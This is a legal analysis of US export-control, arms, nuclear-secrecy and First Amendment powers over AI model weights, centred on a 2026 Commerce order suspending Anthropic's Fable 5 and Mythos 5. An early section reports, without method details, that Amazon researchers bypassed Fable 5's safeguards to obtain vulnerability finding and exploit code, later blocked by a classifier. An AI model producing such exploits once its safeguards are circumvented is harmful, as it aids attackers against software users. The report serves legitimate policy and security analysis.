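While BIS was not enforcing the January 2025 listing, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models through an is-informed letter, a private notice from BIS telling a particular company that it now needs a licence for a stated transaction. This was the first time officials had enforced an export control against an AI model. They did so without settling whether a customer who sends prompts to a model receives an export.

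### From shutdown to release

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

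Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June, after the government learned of Amazon's findings. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes his instruction to apply for a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The instruction included deemed exports, so it covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

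Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It later reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model".

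After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. He had concluded that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for some users of Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that these users were more than 100 American institutions. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, or to foreign employees of those organisations or of Anthropic itself. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

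The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. A foreign engineer at Anthropic could now work on Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, even though the two share an underlying model. Commerce was apparently controlling named products, each with its own safeguards, rather than a particular file of weights.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that had sued over the order, his letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

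Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique Amazon had found more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government. Since no licence requirement remained, those limits depended on Anthropic's agreement.

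### The two authorities Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on section 744.22(b) of the EAR and section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. Under section 744.22(b), BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for a specific export because of an unacceptable risk that a foreign military-intelligence service will use the item or obtain it through diversion.

That power covers any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it has its own ECCN. Closed weights in the United States are subject to the EAR even if they are only EAR99, so BIS can require a licence by letter where the control list does not. ECCN 4E091 was still formally in force in June, but it would have achieved less because it exempted permanent staff and did not cover remote use.

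BIS had mostly used such letters for chips. In April 2025 it told Nvidia to get a licence before sending its H20 chips to China, and the only public record was Nvidia's securities filing, according to the National Law Review. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the letters usually concern particular buyers and often precede public rules. The letter to Anthropic instead covered every foreign person. It also skipped the review that the State, Defense and Energy departments give licence applications. Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval.

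A worldwide ban fits section 744.22 poorly, because the section concerns military-intelligence services in a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS has no obvious reason under that section to control how a hospital in Norway uses Fable 5. The government's best answer is the risk of diversion, since a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in a friendly country and Anthropic might not notice. Officials were already worried that one of Mythos's partners, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China.

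Those worries would justify checking certain customers, but they are a weaker reason for cutting off all foreigners, including those on Anthropic's staff. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the commerce secretary impose interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. One way to do so is to inform a person that a licence is required. But the controls apply to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, and Congress required that process to include public notice and comment.

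Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the required process before treating the models as an emerging technology. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked for the facts behind the military-intelligence finding. Commerce could argue that an interim control is useful only if it can come before identification, and that BIS sought comments in 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI. A developer would answer that a request for comments on AI in general did not identify frontier models, and that the statute's text puts identification before control.

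BIS can also act quickly and publicly through its 0Y521 series, a temporary category for items it has not yet listed. In 2020 it used the series for AI software that analyses satellite images. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do the same for frontier models once it has worked out which technical features matter. Other developers would then know whether the control covered their models.

### Whether sending a prompt is an export

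Both authorities let BIS require licences for exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. *Why Commerce's Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* (Phillips-Robins, 2026) argues that access to a hosted model is none of these. If that is right, Anthropic could have obeyed the letter by keeping the weights in the United States and away from foreign staff, and still served every customer. But few lawyers would have advised Anthropic to rely on this untested reading, because it had 90 minutes to decide and a wilful violation of the export statute can bring up to 20 years in prison.

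Handing over the weights is probably a release of technology, even when the recipient is in the United States. Use of the model is harder to classify, because a customer in Brazil who uses Fable 5 receives only text.

Under the EAR, a company releases technology when an inspection or exchange reveals it to a foreign person. The essay in the Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either. The government could reply that customers may question a model for months and learn in detail what it can do. But learning how a model behaves does not tell them its parameters.

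The deemed-export rule's exemption for object code also helps the developer. An American company can give a foreign employee in Texas a compiled program without a licence, even though a skilled engineer might partly reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that if BIS tolerates that risk, it should not treat a prompt and its answer as a release merely because someone might learn about the model from many such exchanges.

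Commerce can reply that a model is technology, as it classified weights in January 2025, so an exception for software does not apply. It can also reply that the exception covers only people inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an export. The second reply is correct but does not help Commerce much with remote users, since Anthropic sends them no code.

BIS's own advice on cloud computing is harder for the government to explain away. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software or computing power is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. According to WilmerHale, BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Cloud companies have relied on this advice for years, and the opinions were still on the BIS website in June.

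Officials could argue that using Fable 5 differs from renting a server because the user benefits from skills that Anthropic built, rather than just running their own program and data. This is a sensible policy reason to control access, but it does not identify anything that Anthropic ships. Customers who use advanced engineering software over the internet also benefit from skills the seller put into it.

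BIS could openly change its policy. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed agencies to do so if they acknowledge the change and give good reasons, and it expected them to consider people who had relied on the old policy. Lutnick's letter gave no such explanation. But because judicial review of export-control decisions is so limited, a developer might have to show that access falls outside the statute itself.

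Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, gives the government an argument that does not depend on any single answer. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers train their own models on Claude's answers. Commerce could say that large-scale access transfers the model's abilities almost as effectively as handing over the weights would. But the distilled model has different weights, and most customers never attempt distillation, so the argument would best support a limit on bulk use by suspicious accounts. Distillation is a reason access may be dangerous, but BIS must find an export before it can consider the danger.

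Rozenshtein raises a more promising theory for the government, that some of a model's answers may themselves be technology. If an answer contains information needed to develop or use an item under the EAR, the company has plainly sent that technology to the user. The control list already covers technology for developing intrusion software, a category that includes some hacking tools. If Fable 5 wrote detailed instructions for building such a tool and sent them to a user in Moscow, Anthropic might have exported controlled technology even without a letter.

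This theory supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. He required a licence for the models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. Nearly all of Fable 5's answers, such as a summary of a contract, have nothing to do with controlled items. A large part of defensive security work is also sharing information with the people responsible for fixing a vulnerability, and the intrusion-software controls exclude that information.

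The government could answer that it had to stop access until the safeguards worked, because nobody can inspect each reply before it leaves the server. How persuasive this is depends partly on how often the safeguards failed. The argument also faces a legal difficulty, according to the Harvard Law Review essay, because BIS does not treat potential access as a release, and a reply the model has not yet written is at most something a user might obtain.

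### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, an American company that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license to access and use" Fable 5, which it had used to build and run its platform. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers and that the models were informational materials, which some statutes protect from control. It asked the court to vacate the order.

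Legion could show a concrete loss because it had paid for a service it no longer had. The government could have replied that Anthropic chose to disable access for Americans and that Lutnick's letter applied only to foreign persons, but that would not have answered the claim about Legion's Canadian staff. Legion's greater problem was the limit on judicial review. A court can still stop an official who acts entirely outside a statute, but in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court stressed how rarely such claims succeed.

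Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge had decided whether remote access is an export. Had Legion continued, the government would have asked the court to dismiss the case because nothing was left to decide. Legion could have cited *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the government removed a man from the No Fly List after he sued over his placement on it. The Supreme Court let his case proceed because the government had not shown that it would not put him back. Commerce had expressly kept the right to restore its controls on Anthropic, which would have strengthened Legion's argument.

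### Bills to control remote access

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS an express power over remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026), five months before the letter. Its sponsors were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips in foreign data centres, but the House bill is broad enough to cover models too. Four senators introduced a much narrower version.

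| | US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (House) | US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) (Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the export-control statute | Only items on BIS's control list |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to certain countries, such as China |
| Type of access | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure, meaning rented computing, used from outside the United States |
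| Required finding | Use "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| Expiry | None | After 10 years |
| A Canadian using Fable 5 | Covered, if the secretary makes the finding | Not covered |

The Senate version would probably not cover even a Chinese customer of Fable 5, because BIS no longer lists model weights and a customer who sends prompts to a finished model isn't renting infrastructure. Under the House version, Lutnick could have ordered almost everything he demanded in June without having to treat a prompt as an export.

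Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the House bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. WilmerHale reports that BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The government could say that it only wanted Congress to remove any doubt. Courts give little weight to bills that Congress has not enacted, so BIS's years of contrary advice are better evidence than the House vote.

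The Senate had not passed either version by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reported that members of both parties were trying later that month to add chip-export limits to the annual defense bill. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the Act unless Congress passes it, alone or as part of another bill, before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

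BIS acted on remote use of chips without waiting for Congress. Under its November 2026 rule on chips for data centres, it can also impose licence requirements on particular companies by letter, according to The National Law Review. Because that rule depends on someone exporting an object, it would not have covered a model running in Virginia, where neither the chips nor the weights leave the country.

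### Commitments in place of a demand for weights

The powers Lutnick cited in June only let him forbid transfers. They would not have let him order Anthropic to deliver its weights, and he did not ask for them. The ban still put heavy pressure on Anthropic because it stopped the company from selling its best model, even to Americans. Fortune (2026) reports that US officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns.

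Besides offering to repair Fable 5, Anthropic then promised the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, technical staff to work with government testers, and a significant amount of computing power for government research. It described much of this as building on earlier cooperation, so the letter may not have caused all of it. None of the published commitments requires Anthropic to hand over weights, and officials can test a model through Anthropic's servers. But the precise terms remain private, as Spencer Fane points out, and Commerce has published no standard for deciding whether Anthropic has broken them.

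A formal licence condition would have had to relate in some way to the export. Terms that a company accepts in negotiation face no such test, because the company has little reason to sue once its product is back on sale. Officials could in principle have asked for a copy of the weights in return for lifting the ban. Anthropic could have refused and challenged the order, but its models would probably have stayed offline until a court ruled. HSF Kramer advises other companies to consider whether negotiation would bring faster and better results than litigation.

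Kessler told the House committee that developers now know BIS has tools "to limit the dissemination of the models". Those tools work best against a company with foreign customers and staff. If a developer used a model only inside the United States and let only citizens and permanent residents handle it, an is-informed letter would not restrict anything it was doing. Officials who wanted the weights would need a different power.

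## Weights as military or nuclear secrets

Officials who wanted tighter control over weights than the EAR allow could turn to three other sets of rules: the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), through which the State Department regulates arms exports; the Atomic Energy Act, which governs nuclear information; and Executive Order 13526, which governs the government's ordinary classified information. Each can restrict who may hold a file so tightly that its owner can hardly sell it, but none gives an agency an easy way to get a copy.

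### How an item gets onto the Munitions List

The Arms Export Control Act lets the president designate "defense articles" and control their export. The State Department publishes the designations as the United States Munitions List, whose 21 categories include missiles, military electronics and toxic agents. According to Lexaris' *22 CFR Part 120*, the Defense Department must agree to each designation.

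Under the eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, the State Department can designate an item that meets the criteria of an existing entry or performs as well as a listed item. It can also control something new that gives "a critical military or intelligence advantage". New items are held in Category XXI until State writes a proper entry for them. The buyer's intended use does not by itself determine whether an item is controlled. A developer therefore could not keep a model off the list just by promising to sell it only to hospitals, and an army's purchase of a chatbot would not be enough to make it a munition.

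A developer that is unsure can ask State for a commodity jurisdiction determination. Under the eCFR's *General Policies and Processes*, State consults other departments and considers the item's form, function, performance and design history. It must give a preliminary response within 10 working days. The developer can appeal within the department, but the Act bars courts from reviewing a designation.

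### A model built for a weapon

ITAR controls "technical data" as well as weapons. The eCFR's *Technical data* defines the term to include information required to design, produce, operate, repair or modify a defense article, and software "directly related to defense articles". The definition of software, which FindLaw reproduces from an earlier edition, is open-ended and includes algorithms, application programs and a system's logic flow. The weights that guide a missile are therefore technical data whether they count as software or as other information, so the distinction matters less than under the EAR.

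Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* argues that weights may be technical data if they reflect the characteristics of a controlled system, and that a model which identifies targets or guides weapons is unlikely to count as separate from the weapon. An example would be a small model that a company trains to recognise tanks in infrared images and steer a drone into them. The firm cites no rulings, but the text of the definition of technical data supports its argument.

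Some entries cover software directly. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026), a rule issued in August, extends to August 2028 an entry for software "specially designed for intelligence purposes" that analyses the electromagnetic spectrum. State restored that wording in 2015 after deciding that exporters might read a revised entry to exclude intelligence-analysis software. The entry would cover a model trained to pick out enemy radar from intercepted signals, but probably not a general model that can do the same job, because ITAR's definition of "specially designed" excludes software developed for general use.

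A general model that a company adapts for a weapon is harder to classify. Defense articles stay under ITAR after someone builds them into a civilian product. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026), a separate August rule on missile-warning equipment in civil aircraft, applies that principle. It removes certain aircraft from the list but still controls the equipment inside them. Similarly, if the company trains an adapter on missile test data, it can treat the adapter as ITAR-controlled and sell the base model as before. If it adjusts every parameter instead, State could treat the whole file as technical data.

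### A general model that can describe a weapon

Frontier models can already produce information that ITAR probably controls. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, working with an expert who had analysed such questions for the State Department. The testers asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without trying to defeat any safeguards. Every model produced likely technical data in at least one category of the Munitions List. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right, and the State Department had issued no authoritative guidance on such outputs.

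A model's answer can be technical data even if the weights that produced it are not. The developer would argue that the weights, like a general engineering program, are not directly related to any particular weapon. The government would reply that a foreign buyer who gets the weights also gets every answer they can produce, without the developer's filters. That is a good reason to control the weights, but the test under ITAR is whether the information is required for a defense article, and almost everything in a general model has nothing to do with weapons.

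State could avoid the argument by finding that the model itself gives a critical military advantage. It might cite the hacking abilities that worried Commerce in June. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that ITAR covered cryptography as a defense article until 1996, so there is a precedent for listing a general-purpose digital tool. The developer could answer that Commerce has treated weights as its responsibility since January 2025, and that State must consider whether other countries control similar models.

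Such a listing would restrict services as well as the weights themselves, because helping a foreign person use a defense article is a "defense service" that needs State's approval. State could therefore argue that hosting the model for a customer in Brazil is a defense service even if no technology leaves the country. Commerce had no equivalent argument when it restricted Fable 5.

Publishing the weights would not necessarily end ITAR control either. ITAR exempts public-domain information only if it reached the public through certain channels. These include bookstores, libraries and some university research, but not simply posting a file online.

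### What State could require

A company that makes defense articles in the United States must register with the State Department even if it exports nothing. It needs approval before sending technical data abroad or showing them to a foreign employee in the United States, and the department can revoke an approval without notice. Testing a general model can also require approval. Lawfare warns that even an informal discussion with a foreign colleague about how a model could help someone weaponise anthrax may need authorisation.

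These rules limit who may hold the weights, but none requires the owner to deliver a copy. However, the Arms Export Control Act gives officials investigative powers from the older export statute, so they could demand books and records when investigating a suspected violation. This would raise the same dispute over whether weights are records. Officers may also seize munitions that someone is trying to export illegally, such as a drive containing missile-guidance weights at an airport.

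### Nuclear information and private hands

Nuclear weapons information is secret by default, whereas ordinary information is open until an official classifies it. The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Data stay in this category until the government removes them. Arvin Quist's history, *Security Classification of Information*, explains that Congress created the category in 1946 to continue the strict secrecy of the wartime bomb project.

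The definition does not depend on who produced the data. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that information can be Restricted Data from the moment a private laboratory or a student works it out. Officials have applied the Act to private industry. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, reported that the government had classified SILEX, a privately developed process for enriching uranium, and that an Energy Department official recalled at least one other such case.

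The main court decision on private nuclear information is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The writer Howard Morland interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, then wrote an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government accepted that much of his material was public, but argued that the danger lay in revealing concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing the article. Months later a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

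*Progressive* helps the government because it suggests that a new combination of public facts can be Restricted Data. A language model trained on public physics papers might produce such a combination. But the decision binds no other court, and it concerned a finished article that a person could read. It also depended on whether the First Amendment allows the government to stop publication in advance.

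### Whether a model contains what it can produce

Zhang and Henderson suggest that open weights might be born secret if users can retrieve nuclear secrets from them. If a model is closed and its developer can stop it from revealing secrets, they think that only its outputs might be secret, and not its weights.

That distinction is hard to find in the Act. Filters usually run separately from the model, so the weights are the same with or without them. If the file holds a bomb design, an employee or a thief could extract it without the filter. A filter is better evidence that the developer has not *communicated* Restricted Data than that it has none.

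How the model produces the design seems a better guide to whether the weights contain it. If the training data included a leaked weapons document and the model can recite it, the weights contain the design in much the way a compressed file does. If one plain question is enough to make the model combine public facts into a new, accurate design, a court could follow *Progressive* and reach the same conclusion, though the developer would say that no design existed until the model wrote one.

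The government's case is weakest if the model needs weeks of simulations, failed attempts and outside tools to reach a design. The weights then contain the ability to do physics, and a physicist is not Restricted Data just because she could design a bomb. Any design that she or the model produced would be secret. Zhang and Henderson also suggest that only the weights attributable to nuclear information might be secret, but what a model has learned is usually spread over a great many parameters, so a developer could rarely remove the secret portion and keep the rest.

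Developers also have trouble finding out whether their models reveal secrets, because staff without security clearances may not know which answers are both correct and secret. One solution is for the government to test the models. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet for dangerous nuclear information in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. The company had agreed to the tests, which did not establish that Claude's weights were Restricted Data.

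### What the Energy Department could require

Under the Act, communicating Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States carries a sentence of up to life in prison. The maximum is 10 years for someone who only has reason to believe that the data will be used to injure the country. According to Zhang and Henderson, Judge Warren more or less assumed the necessary belief once the government had shown that the information was dangerous. A developer that had publicly warned about its models' nuclear abilities would find it harder to deny that belief.

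The government can also ask a court for an injunction against anyone "about to" violate the Act. This would be its most useful power against a developer planning to release open weights, although the injunction would only block the release and the developer would keep the weights.

The energy secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could issue a subpoena to examine the model. Zhang and Henderson expect officials to use one to evaluate a model's outputs. The Act's subpoena clause covers testimony and documents, so a demand for the weights would depend on whether they count as documents. The secretary or the commission would have a better explanation for needing the weights than most agencies, because only people with clearances could check what information the model contained.

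If officials persuaded a court that the weights were Restricted Data, the government might be able to shut down the business without obtaining a copy. The company could hardly keep giving uncleared engineers and commercial cloud hosts access to the weights without risking prosecution.

### Classified information and government control

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, governs ordinary classification. An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns, produced, commissioned or controls it. The official must also find that disclosure could damage national security and be able to describe the damage. A frontier model might easily meet the damage test, but a model that a company trained with its own money and keeps on its own servers does not meet the ownership or control requirement.

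The order defines control as the authority of the agency that originates information to regulate access to it. Officials would therefore have difficulty arguing that they control weights whenever they regulate who may receive them, as Commerce did in June, because Commerce did not originate Anthropic's weights.

A contract can bring weights under the classification order. If the army gives a developer classified intelligence reports and pays it to fine-tune a model on them, the army can treat the new weights as classified, because they were produced for the government and may reveal what was in the reports. The base weights stay unclassified. The developer must keep the tuned model in an approved facility, let only cleared staff handle it, and may have to return or destroy it when the contract ends. If the contract also entitles the government to a copy of the tuned model, the government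 could end up with the only one.

A transfer has a narrower effect. An agency that installs a commercial model on a classified network will not normally release that copy, since it may now contain classified information. The agency can also classify its own test results. But marking its copy "secret" would not bind the developer, which made the original without any government information and can keep selling access to it.

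Classification restricts who may hold weights but does not compel anyone to hand them over. The Espionage Act comes closer to letting the government demand them. Under section 793 of Title 18, someone who holds information "relating to the national defense" can commit a crime by willfully refusing to deliver it to an official entitled to receive it. A prosecutor might argue that a frontier model is such information, but appeals courts have generally limited the phrase to information the government itself keeps closely held. The official would also need some other law to be "entitled" to the weights.

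The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials order an inventor to keep the contents of a patent application secret while the patent office withholds the patent. An order could cover a training method that a developer tried to patent, but not weights that the developer kept private.

### A proposal to classify AI research

Congress could create a secrecy regime for AI. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), Alex Mark considers how the government might classify AI research as it does nuclear research, so that dangerous findings would be secret as soon as they were made, even at a company or university. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk, supervised the project and describes it as a starting point for further work.

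Mark finds that no agency has this authority now. He argues that under the major questions doctrine, Congress would have to grant it clearly, and he sees the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent. He also wants Congress to exempt the new regime from much of the usual rulemaking procedure. That procedure can take up to 208 days just for approval to collect information from companies, and a definition of dangerous research could be out of date by then.

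Mark acknowledges a weakness in the nuclear comparison. A person who learns how to build a bomb still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, but someone who learns a better training method can use it on computers that are far easier to get. Controlling AI would therefore have to rely more on secrecy than controlling nuclear weapons does, even though one leaker can now reach the whole world within hours.

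The proposal also concerns research more than weights. Congress could define the secret category to include weights, but that would only restrict who may hold them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further by transferring ownership of all fissionable material in the country to a federal commission, with compensation for the owners. Congress did not allow general private ownership again until 1964. A law that copied that transfer would give the government ownership of the weights as well as the power to keep them secret.

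## Weights as speech

A developer could also object to almost any of these demands or bans by arguing that weights are speech. The First Amendment limits what Congress can authorise, so the objection would apply even to a statute that plainly covered weights. No American court appears to have ruled on this objection.

A developer that persuaded a court that weights are speech could still lose. Courts first ask whether the First Amendment covers an activity, and then how strictly to examine the law that burdens it. A law that restricts speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, which requires it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. If a law is aimed at what something does and burdens expression only incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important government interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest.

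### The code decisions

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and needed an export licence to publish its source code. A divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in 1999, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It gave no opinion on object code. The court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but they never decided it. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, though other courts have cited it widely (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

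In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption code on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and compared it to a musical score, which most people also cannot read. But the court called for only intermediate scrutiny because code also performs functions. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that the First Amendment also covers object code that programmers share with each other, but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs.

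Supporters of open models rely on these cases. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment to the NTIA warning that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the amendment limits the government's power over both the publication and the use of open models. Researchers share weights so that others can study and modify them, which is the best evidence that weights can communicate ideas.

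The most recent appellate ruling, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), is less helpful to them. It concerned computer files for printing guns. The court held that the First Amendment can cover code but not "purely functional code". To tell the difference, a judge must look at the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code communicates. The plaintiffs had called their files "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves, which would also fairly describe weights. They lost because they had not explained what the files expressed.

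The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case over New Jersey's restrictions on ghost gun files (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". In September the justices told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

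Under the Third Circuit's test, the First Amendment might cover a weights file in one setting and not in another. A university communicates with people when it releases a small model with a paper so that other researchers can examine how the model represents grammar. A developer that loads a frontier model onto its own servers is only operating a machine, so the First Amendment might not cover the weights in that setting.

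### Whether language models consist of expression

The lawyer Michel Paradis argues for protection without relying on the code decisions. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), he argues that weights are data, not instructions, and that a language model's weights encode a body of human writing that the First Amendment fully protects. People also choose that writing with care, and the Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a social media platform's selection of other people's posts is expressive, even when algorithms carry it out. Paradis would therefore apply strict scrutiny to laws on the size, development or release of language models. He does not make the same claim for models of protein folding or the game of Go.

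The comparison with *NetChoice* is imperfect because a platform's users see the posts it has selected, but nobody can see the training texts by looking at weights. Paradis answers that a compact disc is also unreadable until a machine decodes it. But a disc player reproduces a song that someone recorded, whereas a model usually produces text that nobody wrote. The argument could also hurt a developer in copyright cases. If it told a judge that its weights encode the texts it trained on, authors suing it for infringement would use that statement against it.

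Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein take the opposite view in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They argue that nobody writes weights, since a training process produces them, and that nobody can read them. Developers also design frontier models to produce almost any statement, including ones that neither the developer nor the user believes. Salib (2024) concludes that a model's answers are not protected speech either, though laws that burden tools for speaking still get some review.

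Rozenshtein adds that people use weights mainly to make a computer do something. He borrows an example from Orin Kerr: handing someone a new padlock is the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also conclude that weights are predominantly functional and that distributing them is conduct. Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write for training but not the resulting weights. Their paper, *Governing AI R&D*, is an earlier version of Mark's paper on secrecy for AI research.

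The argument from function is stronger than the argument from unreadability. Much protected expression is unreadable without a machine, and researchers can partly interpret weights by computation. But when a government seeks to restrict or obtain a frontier model, it is nearly always because of what the model can do, and the code decisions let the government regulate that.

The sceptics Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein still agree that a court should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. Rozenshtein would also apply the First Amendment if someone released weights as a protest against AI regulation, or if a ban on sharing them stopped people from using models at all. Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment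 protections either way.

Much of this debate concerns open models, where the government would probably be trying to stop publication. An agency burdens expression differently when it demands a private copy of the weights or orders a developer to change its model.

### Forbidding publication

A developer has its best First Amendment claim when it wants to release weights to the public and officials forbid it. The order would stop a willing speaker from reaching a willing audience before anything was published. Courts call this a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country. The judge in *Progressive* thought the hydrogen-bomb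 article met that standard, but Mark and Scher doubt that speculative dangers from AI would.

Officials might require a licence for publication instead of banning it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court said that the censor must decide quickly, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the government must bear the burden of proof. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for models could meet these conditions, and that a content-neutral system might not have to meet all of them. An is-informed letter would have trouble meeting them, since BIS need not publish a standard or go to court to defend its decision.

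A First Amendment claim could also get a developer into court where other objections would not. The export-control statute limits judicial review, but under *Webster v. Doe* (1988) courts do not read a statute to bar constitutional claims unless it clearly says so. A developer could therefore probably get a ruling on whether a publication ban violated its right to speak, even if no court would review whether BIS had followed the statute.

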